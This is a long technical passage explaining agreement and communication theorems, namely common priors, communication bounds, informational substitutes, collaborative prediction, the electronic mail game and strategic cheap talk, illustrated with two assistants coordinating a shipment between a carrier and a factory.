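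The search for a common prior fails here as well. A prior probability is an average of the posteriors, so any prior that fits the first firm's posteriors gives the event a probability of 1/2, while any prior that fits the second firm's gives it 0.7. No prior can do both, so the check fails after every round and the firms never reach Aaronson's method.

The lemma about finding a common prior allows exceptions of probability zero, and the case of the two firms may be such an exception. If the second firm reported 0.70 when profitable and 0.69 when losing money, its report would reveal its result. The nine-state case is not such an exception, because almost any other weights for states 1, 2 and 3 would also leave Alice and Bob with different estimates.

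That lemma extends a theorem of Hellman's, which limits how many times the parties' partitions can become finer before a common prior exists. The theorem applies to information from any source, while a conversation can only pass on what one of the parties already knows. The theorem also uses a very weak sense of "common prior". After the nine-state exchange, a prior that put all its weight on state 4 would match both parties' posteriors, because both would be certain of state 4 if it were true. But the true state is 1, which this prior gives zero probability, so it gives Alice and Bob no way to settle on a number.

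Alice and Bob could decide to use the average of their priors, but that would be a compromise and not something either had learned. It would also not meet the paper's standard, because Nayebi defines agreement by the estimates that the agents derive from their own priors. By that standard, no exchange, however long, brings Alice and Bob within 0.1 of each other, so the upper bound is false for them. Where the parties' posteriors do fit a common prior that gives the true state a positive probability, Aaronson's theorem already applies.

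### What the lower bounds measure

An upper bound gives a number of messages that is enough for agreement. Proving that agreement takes more messages when priors differ requires a lower bound that rises as the priors move apart.

The original 2025 paper proved a lower bound of order MN² log(1/ε) bits, which the current version keeps. For some tasks and priors, no method of communication can succeed with fewer bits. Nayebi proved this using a case in which all the agents have the same uniform prior. The bound therefore also holds for a framework that permits different priors, but it doesn't show how many extra bits, if any, those differences require. For one task and two agents, it is of the same order as the log(1/ε) bits that Aaronson proved necessary with a common prior.

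*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* adds two bounds that include the prior distance, ν. One applies to "smooth" exchanges, which must leave the agents' posteriors clearly closer together than their priors were. This bound has ν + log(1/ε) in place of log(1/ε). The theorem takes ν to be at most 1, so the difference is small. With ε = 0.1, log(1/ε) is about 3.3 in base 2, so ν raises the bound by at most about 30%.

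The other new bound, of order MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)], grows with the number of states. It applies to exchanges in which each bit can change the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor, such as 2. A message that rules out a state changes its likelihood relative to the remaining states by an infinite factor, so the bound does not cover the exact messages in the nine-state exchange. It also does not cover parties who send each other their files.

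We can compare the bounds for two agents and two tasks with 20 yes-or-no features each, a prior distance of 0.5, and ε = δ = 0.1.

| Bound | What it covers | Expression | Value before constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, original | Every method of communication | MN² log(1/ε) | 27 bits |
| Lower, added | Exchanges that bring posteriors closer together | MN²[ν + log(1/ε)] | 31 bits |
| Lower, added | Messages of limited effect, under further conditions | MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)] | 4.2 million bits |
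| Upper | Claimed for all priors | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) | 18.6 million messages |

For the bound of 4.2 million bits to apply, the agents must also establish a common prior before using it to agree, and their partitions must link all the states in a single network without loops. In the four-state example, Alice's cells link state 1 to 2 and state 3 to 4, and Bob's link state 2 to 3, forming a chain. In any such network, one can work out a common prior by following the links, as long as every posterior is positive. If the agents knew each other's posteriors in every cell, they could do this before sending a message, and Aaronson's theorem would then give an upper bound that did not depend on D. The Dν term must therefore come either from having to discover those posteriors through weak messages or from the requirement to establish a common prior first.

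In a June 2026 talk with the same title, Nayebi informally described this result as holding for "well-behaved finite-bit Bayesian communication". The theorem covers a much smaller class than that phrase suggests. It does not show that two assistants that can state facts from their files, or send estimates that rule out possibilities, need millions of bits just because their priors differ.

### Limited computing power and noisy messages

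The results so far assume that agents can do unlimited computation between messages. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* also considers agents that can only evaluate the function for a given state and draw random samples from one another's priors. As in Aaronson's procedure, they build trees of samples and add a little random noise to their messages. The noise can also represent unclear or concealed intentions. The proof works for noise that becomes steadily less likely as it gets larger, but not for noise that is equally likely to take any value within a range.

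The time needed in this setting is exponential in D, the number of states. Each extra feature doubles D, so the time is doubly exponential in the number of features. With 20 features, D is about a million, and it appears in the exponent.

The paper's worked example leaves this part out. It assumes two agents with a common prior and one task, with ε = δ = 1/2. It also requires the agents to imitate ideal Bayesians only loosely, so that a referee's chance of reaching any given verdict on the exchange may differ by up to 1/2 from what it would be if the agents were ideal. The number of samples and evaluations would be about 10^(10^13.28), which has some 19 trillion digits. For the same ε and δ, Aaronson's calculation gave a number with just over 11,000 digits. Both are upper limits from particular proofs, and the gap between them suggests that neither is a good guide to how much computation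 the problem requires.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed by procedures that use such trees. Suppose two priors differ only in the probability of a very rare event, such as a fire in the ship's hold, to which one agent assigns one in a million and the other almost nothing. An agent that learns about the other's prior only by sampling needs roughly a million samples to have a good chance of seeing the difference. In general, a prior distance of ν can require about 1/ν samples, and the paper constructs cases where ν shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows.

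Before any evidence arrives, such a difference can move an estimate by at most half of ν, so it hardly matters. But if the ship's smoke detector goes off, the prior probability of a fire has a large effect on both estimates. The paper concludes that developers should concentrate their checks on dangerous cases rather than spread them evenly.

All of this assumes that each agent can sample from the others' priors. The carrier's assistant would need a way to draw cases with the probabilities that the factory's assistant assigns them before reading its file. If the two companies bought their systems from competing developers, they may not have that access.

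### Being understood without sharing a prior

The parties may also want to exchange facts, and different priors cause much less difficulty there. *Compression without a common prior* (Brendan Juba, Adam Tauman Kalai, Sanjeev Khanna and colleagues, 2011) studies a sender who wants to tell a receiver which item on a long list is the right one, such as the cause of a delay. If both parties know how likely each cause is, they can use short codes for likely causes and longer ones for rare causes. A cause with probability 1/16 then takes about four bits. If their priors differ, the receiver may read a short code as the wrong cause.

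Their method works as long as the two parties' probabilities for any cause differ by at most a known factor α. The parties share a table that assigns a long random string of bits to every cause. The sender transmits just enough of the intended cause's string to distinguish it from the string of every other cause she considers at least 1/α² times as likely as the intended one. The receiver then picks the cause he considers most likely among those whose strings begin with the transmitted bits.

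The receiver always picks the right cause. To prefer another, he would have to consider it at least as likely as the right one. The sender's probabilities for the two causes are each within a factor of α of his, so she would consider the other cause at least 1/α² times as likely as the right one. But she has already sent enough bits to exclude every such cause.

The length of the message follows from counting the possible rivals. If the sender gives the right cause probability p, at most α²/p causes can have a probability of at least p/α². Telling them apart takes about log(1/p) + 2 log α bits, plus a small constant. With p = 1/16 and α = 4, the sender needs about eight bits instead of four. The number of extra bits depends on α and does not grow with the length of the list.

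Alice's and Bob's probabilities in the altered example differ by a factor of at most 1.8, so their different priors would add less than two bits to such a message. But their estimates would still differ no matter how many bits they exchanged. A receiver can understand a message perfectly and still disagree with the sender about what it implies. The method also requires that neither party rules out anything the other thinks possible, because α would be infinite if one did.

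### Outcomes and other evidence

Collina and colleagues proved that parties can agree without a common prior. This is consistent with the altered example because the parties in their proof, unlike those in the example, see the outcome of every case. Suppose that for each of 300 shipments, Alice ends at a 1/3 chance of lateness and Bob at 1/2, and 120 arrive late. The actual rate is 0.4, so neither party's reports are calibrated, and no rate could have matched both. Conversation calibration requires both parties to be right on average over those same cases, so it rules out the final exchange in the altered example. To meet the condition, Alice and Bob would have to learn from the record, and their reports would then move closer together.

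Unlimited evidence of other kinds may not have this effect. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz (2016) studied two Bayesians who see the same endless series of signals but never observe the answer. Earlier theorems had shown that such observers end up agreeing if they know how likely each signal is under each possible answer. The 2016 paper examines what happens when the observers are also unsure of those likelihoods.

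Suppose the two assistants want to know whether a ship's cooling system is faulty. Both receive its alarm log, which shows an alarm on 60% of several thousand days. If they knew that a faulty system triggers the alarm on 60% of days and a sound one on 40%, every additional month of data would be further evidence of a fault, and both would approach certainty that the system was faulty. But suppose they know much less about the alarm, and think that a faulty system could have any alarm rate between 50% and 100%, with all rates equally likely, and that a sound one could have any rate between 0% and 100%.

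Under these assumptions, an alarm rate of 60% is twice as likely with a fault as without one, because a fault concentrates the same total probability in half the range. If the factory's assistant started with a 0.5 probability of a fault and the carrier's with 0.2, they end at 2/3 and 1/3. Both already know the rate is 60%, and more data can only confirm that, so the gap remains.

The uncertainty about the alarm here is very large, but Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz proved that a tiny amount can be enough to prevent agreement. Even if both observers are nearly certain how the signals work, small differences in how they treat the remaining possibilities can leave their beliefs far apart in the end. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the probabilities they assign to signal rates fall as those rates get further from the ones they expect.

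If engineers opened the cooling systems of many ships and reported which were faulty, both assistants could learn whether a 60% alarm rate usually indicates a fault. Without such inspections, two assistants with different priors can read the same complete log, understand each other's messages and still give different answers.

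## When an agreed estimate is accurate

Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the results differ. Like Lehrer and Samet's two firms, each gives a probability of 1/2 whatever their own coin shows, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other's estimates. Telling each other their results would settle the question.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) calls this a *false consensus*. Well-built AI systems can reach one too. Suppose customs holds a shipment whenever the code on the carrier's form differs from the code on the factory's form, and each form is independently equally likely to show code A or code B. The two assistants will agree that every shipment has a 1/2 probability of being held, but neither will know which shipments customs will hold.

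As with the firms, an exact report would reveal the evidence behind it if one code were slightly more likely than the other. If the carrier's form showed code A 51% of the time, the factory's assistant would report 0.49 when its own form showed A and 0.51 when it showed B. But assistants that rounded to the nearest 0.05 would both send 0.50 and lose this information. Assistants that stopped as soon as two reports were within 0.05 of each other would stop one message too early.

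*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) measures the accuracy of an agreed estimate by comparing it with the pooled estimate that information aggregation requires. A party is accurate if the average squared difference between its estimate and the pooled estimate is small. If both files together support a 0.3 chance of lateness, an estimate of 0.3 is fully accurate, whether or not the shipment arrives on time.

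### Substitutes and complements

Two pieces of evidence are *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and *complements* if each is worth more. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines both terms relative to a particular decision or prediction problem. For a forecast, we can measure the worth of a piece of evidence by how much it reduces average squared error.

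Suppose half of all shipments are late. Each of two files contains a warning for 80% of late shipments and 20% of punctual ones. Within each group, a warning in one file does not change the chance of a warning in the other. With no file, the best estimate is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. With one file, the estimate is 0.8 or 0.2, and the error is 0.16. With both files, the estimate is 0.94 after two warnings, 0.06 after none and 0.5 after one, and the average error is 0.118.

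| Evidence | Error with no file | With one file | With both | Worth of first file | Worth of second file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same warning in both files | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Separate warnings | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.118 | 0.09 | 0.042 |
| Two customs codes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The warnings are substitutes and the customs codes are complements, but these labels depend on the question as well as the files. If the assistants wanted to know how many of the two forms show code A, the second form would be worth exactly as much as the first.

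Kong and Schoenebeck define substitutes and complements by probability alone. Files are substitutes if they are independent once the outcome is known, as the separate warnings are, and complements if they are independent before it is known, as the codes are. This doesn't always match the definition based on squared error. Suppose only 1% of shipments are late, and each file contains a warning for half of the late ones and 5% of the others. One warning raises the estimate to about 9%, and two raise it to about 50%. The first file reduces squared error by 0.0004 and the second by a further 0.0010, so the files are complements under the squared-error definition. They are still independent given the outcome, which makes them substitutes under Kong and Schoenebeck's.

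### From agreement to accuracy

Kong and Schoenebeck show that two Bayesians with a common prior agree after one announcement each if their files are independent given the outcome and they state exact probabilities. In the example with separate warnings, the carrier's assistant sees a warning and says 0.8. If the factory's assistant also sees one, it says 0.94, and the carrier's assistant moves to 0.94. If the factory's assistant sees none, it says 0.5, and the carrier's assistant moves to 0.5. This 0.5 is the estimate they would reach by pooling their files, whereas the 0.5 in the customs codes example was a false consensus. An outsider who saw only the final number could not tell the two cases apart.

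The main theorem also covers vaguer messages, and its proof measures information in bits. A question with two equally likely answers starts with one bit of uncertainty. One warning file removes 0.28 bits, and both files together remove 0.46, which is less than twice as much. One customs code alone removes none of the uncertainty, but both codes together remove the whole bit.

Suppose the parties talk until neither file alone would reduce the uncertainty of an outsider who had heard every message by more than ε bits. Files that are independent given the outcome remain so after any conversation, and together they give at most the sum of the information each gives alone. So the conversation has missed at most 2ε bits, or nε bits with n parties. This limit on the combined information fails for the customs codes, where each code alone gives the outsider no information but the two together give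 a full bit.

Frongillo and colleagues prove a similar result for squared error, under a condition they call *rectangle substitutes*. A rectangle is the set of situations that remain possible after separately narrowing down what each party's file could contain, as messages do. The condition requires the files to be substitutes within every rectangle.

This is stricter than requiring them to be substitutes at the start. Suppose both files record whether there is a storm, which happens half the time, and each also contains one of the customs codes. The chance of lateness is 0.7 with a storm and 0.3 without one. Mismatched codes add 0.1 to it and matching codes subtract 0.1. At the start, one file reduces squared error by 0.04, because it reveals whether there is a storm, and adding the second reduces it by only another 0.01. But once both assistants commonly know whether there is a storm, one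 file alone gives no further reduction, while adding the second still reduces the error by 0.01. The assistants will agree on 0.7 in every storm, although pooling their files would give 0.6 or 0.8. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which restates the theorem, accordingly specifies "a particular notion of informational substitutes".

The proof starts from two parties, Alice and Bob, whose estimates are already close on average. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bands, placed so that the two estimates rarely fall in different bands. If Alice tells Bob only which band her estimate is in, his estimate hardly changes, because he could nearly always have guessed the band from his own estimate.

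Alice's file may contain much more than the band. But the rest of it is of little use to an outsider who knows only the band, because it can move the outsider's estimate only within a narrow range. If the files are substitutes, it is no more useful to Bob than to the outsider, so Bob must already be close to the pooled estimate. This argument fails for the customs codes, because Alice's code is useless to the outsider but settles the question for Bob.

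The theorem defines ε as a quarter of the average squared gap between the two estimates, and bounds each party's average squared distance from the pooled estimate by 10ε^(1/3). The cube root makes this a weak guarantee. To guarantee a typical distance of at most 0.1 from the pooled estimate, ε can be at most one in a billion, so the parties' own estimates must typically be within about 0.00006 of each other. If the typical gap is 0.1, the theorem guarantees nothing. It is best read as showing that complete agreement implies complete accuracy, and that close enough agreement still implies approximate accuracy.

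A small violation of the condition raises the bound only slightly. If the files fail to be substitutes by at most δ on average, for every way of dividing the possibilities into rectangles, the bound becomes 10ε^(1/3) + δ. In the storm example, δ is 0.01 and the parties agree exactly, so ε is 0 and the bound is 0.01, which equals their actual loss.

The rectangle substitutes condition also limits late reversals, such as the one in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's example, where two parties repeat 1/4 and then jump to 3/4. Under this condition, parties who are very close on average after some message stay fairly close on average afterward, because they are already near an estimate that no further message can improve.

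Squared error can be tiny even when two parties disagree greatly about a rare event, such as when one puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and the other at one in a hundred. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extend their theorem to other measures, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which that gap is large. For the theorem to hold under another measure, the files must be substitutes under that measure too.

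All of these results assume honest parties, but complements give a self-interested party a reason to delay sharing. In a prediction market, each trader earns money for improving the current forecast. If Alice reveals her coin first, the forecast stays at 1/2 and she earns nothing. If she waits until Bob has revealed his, revealing hers moves the forecast to the correct answer and she earns the whole reward. Chen and Waggoner prove that, under strict versions of their conditions, traders with substitutes reveal what they know immediately in every equilibrium, while traders with complements delay as long as they can.

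### Improvement without pooling

An exchange can make the parties' estimates more accurate without pooling their evidence. Hearing another message never makes a Bayesian with a correct prior less accurate on average. Collina and colleagues proved nearly the same under a weaker condition, that the parties are conversation-calibrated.

Suppose that in the storm example, only the factory's file records the weather. The carrier's assistant starts at 0.5, hears 0.7 and moves to 0.7. The average squared distance between its estimate and the pooled estimate falls from 0.05 to 0.01. A tester who compared its accuracy before and after the conversation would count this as a success. But the remaining 0.01 comes from the customs codes, and exchanging more probabilities will not reduce it. To detect it, the tester would have to compare the final estimate with one made from both files.

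The claim that the agreed estimate matches the pooled estimate is much stronger, and the theorems about substitutes support it only for Bayesians who share a prior and whose files meet the substitutes condition. Neither company can easily check that condition, because doing so means comparing how useful the two confidential files are separately and together.

### A benchmark that needs no prior

*Collaborative Prediction* sets a target between improvement and full pooling. The final reports should be at least as accurate as the best model in a chosen class of models that can read both files. As in the earlier work by Collina and colleagues, the parties handle a long series of cases, see each outcome, and need no prior.

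Each party has a class of models that use only that party's file. A series of reports has *no regret* to such a class if its total squared error is no higher than that of the best single model in the class, chosen with hindsight. It has *no swap regret* if the same holds separately within each group of cases that received the same report. This is harder to achieve because the best model can be different for each group.

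For example, the carrier's assistant reports 0.3 for 100 shipments, and 30 are late, so it is calibrated. But its own file shows an engine fault for 50 of these shipments. Of those 50, 25 were late, compared with 5 of the other 50. Using this evidence to report 0.5 after a fault and 0.1 otherwise would have reduced the assistant's average squared error from 0.21 to 0.17. The assistant therefore has swap regret to any class that contains this simple model.

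Each party must have *no conversation swap regret*, a condition that also sorts the cases by the other party's previous report. It implies conversation calibration if the class includes models that always give the same number. The reverse is not true. The Converse wrapper is conversation-calibrated but can easily have swap regret, because it stops using the underlying model after its first message.

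The *weak-learning condition* connects the models that read one file to those that read both. For any set of cases, the best constant is the single number that would have the lowest squared error as an estimate for all of them. If some two-file model beats that constant by a given margin, the condition requires that some one-file model beat it too. The one-file model's margin can be much smaller, but it must have a positive minimum that depends only on the two-file model's margin.

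### How one-file models can match a two-file model

In machine learning, *boosting* means building an accurate predictor from models that are only slightly better than guessing. The boosting argument in *Collaborative Prediction* is a proof by contradiction. Leaving out small errors, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose the parties have reached a round whose reports have no swap regret to the carrier's class or to the factory's.
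2. Suppose also that some two-file model is more accurate than these reports. If we sort the cases by report, the model must be more accurate within at least one group, such as the cases that received a report of 0.3.
3. Within that group, 0.3 is the best constant, because otherwise a model that always gave the better number would show swap regret. The two-file model therefore beats the best constant.
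4. By the weak-learning condition, some model that reads only one file also beats 0.3 on this group.
5. That is impossible if the reports have no swap regret. So the two-file model in step 2 cannot exist.

The parties still have to produce the round in step 1. Alice's reports have no swap regret relative to her class, and Bob's have none relative to his. If her reports in one round match his in the next, the same series of numbers has no swap regret relative to either class.

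Different cases may reach agreement in different rounds, though, and a series drawn from several rounds might not meet either condition. The procedure avoids this by running every conversation for the same number of rounds, K, even after the parties agree. If K is 1,000, there is at least one round where no more than about 5% of the reports differ from those of the previous round by 0.1 or more, apart from errors the parties make while learning. Later rounds cannot be much less accurate than this one, so the final reports also match the best two-file model, up to a small error.

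Linear models with bounded weights satisfy the weak-learning condition. A linear model of both files is the sum of a part that uses the carrier's file and a part that uses the factory's. If the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the parts must be too. If the two-file model beats the best constant by γ, some one-file model beats that constant by at least γ²/(16C²), where C is the largest value that either part can take. With C = 1 and γ = 0.1, that is only about 0.0006, but any positive number is enough for the argument.

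In the long run, two assistants that meet the conditions are therefore at least as accurate as the best linear model of both files, whatever process generates the cases. Each assistant learns only from its own file and the messages, and the length of the messages doesn't depend on the size of the files. A second version of the theorem covers parties that send action messages, with utility in place of squared error.

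How useful this guarantee is depends on how accurate the best linear model is. For the customs codes, that model also predicts 1/2 every time, so the assistants meet the guarantee even though their estimates don't distinguish one case from another. In other cases, the assistants may do better than the guarantee. Suppose a shipment is late only if the carrier's file shows a storm and the factory's file shows a strike, each of which happens half the time. The best linear model has a squared error of 1/16. But two Bayesians who knew this rule would predict perfectly, because the carrier's assistant would report 1/2 in a storm and 0 otherwise, and the factory's assistant could then work out whether the shipment would be late.

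### Which assumptions are necessary

*Collaborative Prediction* also tests whether the parties could manage with less. One shortcut would be for each party to send its best estimate once and let some formula combine the two. In the paper's counterexample, the outcome is +1 or −1. Alice's file contains random noise, also +1 or −1, and Bob's contains the sum of the outcome and the noise. Together they could subtract one from the other and get the answer exactly. Alice's noise alone is unrelated to the outcome, so her best estimate is always 0 and no formula can extract anything from it. Bob's best estimate is half of his number, which leaves an average squared error of 1/2. (The paper's appendix gives 1/4, which appears to be an arithmetical slip.)

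Conversation solves this problem. If Bob's number is 2 or −2, he already knows the outcome. If it is 0, he says 0, and Alice, whose file was useless on its own, learns that the outcome must be the opposite of her noise. Averaging two systems' first answers, or combining them with any other fixed formula, can therefore lose information that a single reply would have recovered.

The storm-and-strike example shows why ordinary regret is too weak a condition. Suppose the reports are always 1/2 in a storm and 0 otherwise. Their squared error is 1/8, which matches the best linear model of either file alone, so they have no regret to either class. But the best linear model of both files has an error of 1/16. Swap regret reveals the problem because all the storm cases received the same report, and among them the factory's strike record predicts every outcome.

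The weak-learning condition is also necessary for this kind of argument. If it fails, there is some set of cases in which a two-file model beats the best constant but no one-file model does. If both parties report that constant every time, neither has swap regret, but their estimate is worse than the two-file model's. The customs codes are an example if the class of two-file models includes products of one term from each file, since such a product can represent whether the codes match.

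Without a limit on the weights, even linear models fail the weak learning condition. The useful signal may be a tiny difference between two very noisy records, which a two-file model can isolate by subtraction and then magnify with large weights. In one such example, the noise is ten times as large as the signal and no weight can exceed 1. The best two-file model then reduces squared error by about 0.10, and the best one-file model reduces it by about 0.01. A version of the substitutes condition for classes of models would guarantee that some one-file model achieves at least half of the joint improvement. Bounded linear models therefore satisfy weak learning without satisfying that version of substitutes, so the theorem covers cases that the substitutes condition would exclude.

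The guaranteed rate of learning is extremely slow. For linear models, the bound on excess error per case shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/56), ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of cases. Halving the bound would take about 72 quadrillion times as many cases. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses every shipment, and *Collaborative Prediction* suggests that milder assumptions might improve it. The current bound shows that learning is possible in principle, but it is almost no help in estimating how many shipments the two companies would need.

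For a one-off question, the theorem again requires the parties to be Bayesians with a common and correct prior. After K rounds, their expected squared error exceeds that of the best bounded linear model by at most an amount proportional to K^(−1/6), so halving the bound on this excess takes 64 times as many rounds. The result holds for every prior they might share, even if their files aren't substitutes.

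## From a shared estimate to joint action

Suppose the two assistants have agreed on an estimate that is as accurate as their files allow. How much this helps the companies act together depends on whether they want the same outcome and whether one of them can act alone.

If the companies had a single owner, only the total cost would matter, and the backup truck would be worth hiring at any probability of delay above 0.12. Assistants that estimated 0.11 and 0.13 would recommend different actions, but the choice between them would make little difference to the owner's expected cost. At 0.13, going without the truck costs $6,500 on average, only $500 more than hiring it. If two estimates differ by ε, a party that follows the other's recommendation loses, by its own estimate, at most ε times the $50,000 cost of a late shipment. The assistants therefore need to agree only on an action in this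 case, and the short action messages that Collina and colleagues analyzed are enough for that.

This assumes that an assistant acts on the probability it reports. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) cites experiments by Yamin and colleagues in which language models' decisions were inconsistent with the probabilities they reported. Two such models could agree on a probability of 0.05 and still hire the truck.

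### When both must move

Small disagreements can cause large losses when an action works only if both parties take it. Suppose a storm may close the usual port. Each company gains $10,000 if the storm comes and both switch to a second port, with the carrier diverting the ship and the factory sending its trucks there. A company that switches without the other, or without a storm, loses $20,000. A company that stays with the usual port neither gains nor loses money.

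If each company could count on the other to switch, switching would be worthwhile at any storm probability above 2/3. Assistants with estimates of 0.65 and 0.69 are in ε-agreement for ε = 0.05, but if each acts on its own estimate, one company switches alone and loses $20,000. The ε-agreement on actions that Collina and colleagues proved does not prevent this, because it still lets the parties name different actions. Letting one assistant decide for both companies would avoid the mismatch, but it would then have to tell the other assistant, and the message might not arrive.

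*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes this problem. Suppose the prior probability of a storm is 0.49, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, and the carrier's assistant learns for certain whether one is coming. If it is, the assistant's system automatically sends a message, and the two systems then exchange confirmations until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the exchange lasts 100 messages on average. Each assistant then decides, knowing only what its own system has sent and received.

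| Who decides | What it has seen | Chance that switching fails | Best average result of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | No storm | 1 | −$20,000 |
| Factory | No message | at least 0.990 | −$19,715 |
| Carrier | A storm, but no confirmation | at least 0.503 | −$5,075 |
| Factory | One message, but no reply to its confirmation | at least 0.503 | −$5,075 |

Without a storm, the carrier stays with the usual port. A factory that hears nothing is 99% sure that there is no storm, so it stays too. If there is a storm and the carrier gets no confirmation, either its own message got lost (probability 0.01) or the confirmation did (probability 0.99 × 0.01). The first is slightly more likely, because the factory sends a confirmation only if the message arrives. If the message got lost, the factory has heard nothing and stays. A carrier that switched would therefore be slightly more likely than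 not to switch alone, so it stays.

The factory can now reason in the same way about a missing reply to its confirmation, and the odds are the same at every later step. Neither company ever switches, even after 100 messages, although both assistants correctly assign the storm a probability of 1 as soon as the first message arrives.

The two systems would do better with fewer messages. Suppose the carrier's system sends one message and the factory's system cannot confirm. In a storm, the carrier is 99% sure that the message arrived. If the factory switches whenever it receives the message, switching is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $20,000 = $9,700 to the carrier, so both can switch. Both staying put is still an equilibrium. Confirmations do harm because they make each party's decision depend on a final message that the other may not have received.

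According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's result also holds with a more realistic sequence of messages than the one in his game, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. It may also hold when the players choose whether to send a message.

### Common p-belief

The one-message version works even though the parties never have common knowledge of the storm. The concept of *common p-belief*, introduced by Monderer and Samet (1989) in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, explains why. Something is common p-belief if both parties believe it with probability at least p, both believe with probability at least p that both do, and so on without end.

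To establish common p-belief, it is enough to find an event that both parties believe with probability at least p whenever it happens. In the one-message version, that event is "a storm is coming and the factory has received the message". When it happens, the factory is certain of it and the carrier believes it with probability 0.99, so the storm is common 0.99-belief. A company gains by switching if it believes with probability above 2/3 that the storm is coming and the other will switch, so 0.99 is enough.

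With unlimited confirmations, the storm is not common p-belief for any p above 0.497, however many messages arrive. A long chain of "each knows that the other knows" is therefore a poor measure of how close two parties are to common knowledge. But if a company that switched ports in vain lost only $5,000, the required p would fall to 1/3, and both companies could switch even with unlimited confirmations.

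The same approximation works for Aumann's theorem. Monderer and Samet proved that if two parties with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1993), in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, tightened the limit to 1 − p and showed that it cannot be lower. An example with three states, whose prior weights are 1, 9 and 1, reaches this limit. Alice cannot tell the first state from the second, Bob cannot tell the second from the third, and both estimate the probability that the state is one of the first two. If the true state is the second, Alice's estimate is 1 and Bob's is 0.9. Each of them also gives the second state itself a probability of 0.9, so their estimates are common 0.9-belief and differ by 0.1.

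Companies that face many storms could estimate the relevant p from a record rather than by reasoning about beliefs. If the factory has switched ports after 97 of the carrier's last 100 messages, the carrier has good reason to expect it to switch again. Kang proves that in a game that repeats forever, agents that update on each other's past actions and choose by sampling from their beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing its own behaviour alone. The agents need no joint training, but the proof requires each agent's initial beliefs to allow for what the other actually does.

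An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, such as both companies staying put in every storm. Kang also finds that agents that plan only one round ahead should reach no more than an equilibrium of the single round. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Kang's simulations fit the theory, but they used copies of one open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, playing against each other, so they do not test systems from different developers.

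### When the sender wants a different plan

The companies in the storm example gain or lose together, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Suppose instead that the carrier wants the factory to plan for a delay five hours longer than the actual one, so that nobody complains if unloading is slow. The ship's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 hours, and only the carrier's assistant knows it. The factory must decide what delay to plan for when it schedules the restart of its production line. Its loss is the square of the difference between the planned delay and the actual delay, and the carrier's loss is the square of the difference between the planned delay and the one the carrier prefers. The carrier's bias is five hours, or 0.05 of the whole range.

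If the factory believed exact reports, the carrier would add five hours. If the factory then subtracted five, the carrier would add ten. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that in every equilibrium of such a game, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. The theorem is correct, but its proof needed a repair, which Kono and Kandori (2021) made in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

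The number of intervals follows from a condition that *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses for this version of the game. After each message, the factory plans for the middle of the interval it has heard. If the delay falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the carrier must be indifferent between the two resulting plans. Otherwise, it would send the wrong message for delays just to one side of the boundary. The carrier's ideal plan is then five hours past the boundary, so this point must be halfway between the two midpoints. That halfway point is past the boundary by a quarter of the difference in the intervals' widths, so each interval must be 20 hours wider than the one before.

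Three intervals fit into 100 hours, with widths of 13⅓, 33⅓ and 53⅓. Four do not, because even if the first had zero width, the others would need 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 hours. The carrier can therefore send at most three distinguishable messages, which lead the factory to plan for about 7, 30 or 73 hours.

| Carrier's bias | Most messages that can differ in meaning | Factory's typical error |
|---|---|---|
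| 1 hour | 7 | 5.7 hours |
| 5 hours | 3 | 12.6 hours |
| 10 hours | 2 | 17.6 hours |
| 25 hours or more | 1 (no information) | 28.9 hours |

"Typical error" here means the square root of the average squared error. The equilibria here are the best ones, and there is always another in which the factory ignores everything the carrier sends. Three messages carry less than two bits, and longer messages would not help, because the carrier's incentive limits this exchange, not the size of the channel. The carrier also does worse than it would if it could commit itself to reporting the truth, since the factory's plan typically misses the carrier's ideal by 13.6 hours instead of exactly five.

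An unreliable channel can improve communication slightly. Blume and colleagues give an example with a bias of 0.1 in which the channel replaces one message in 126 with a random one. A report of a short delay might then be an error, so the factory plans for somewhat longer, which is closer to what the carrier wants. This makes a third message possible, and the factory's average squared error falls by about 3%. They also cite Krishna and Morgan, who found that a two-way conversation before the final report can help for almost every bias. One exception is a bias of 1/18, or about 5.6 hours, where no protocol in a very general class can improve on plain messages.

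All this assumes that the factory cannot check what the carrier reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of talk, in which lying carries no penalty, with an older approach in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. If the port authority signed the carrier's arrival estimate, the factory could assume the shortest possible delay whenever the carrier didn't show it. Any carrier expecting a longer delay would then prefer to show the signed estimate, and the factory would learn the truth without seeing the rest of the file.

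### Misreporting and the record of outcomes

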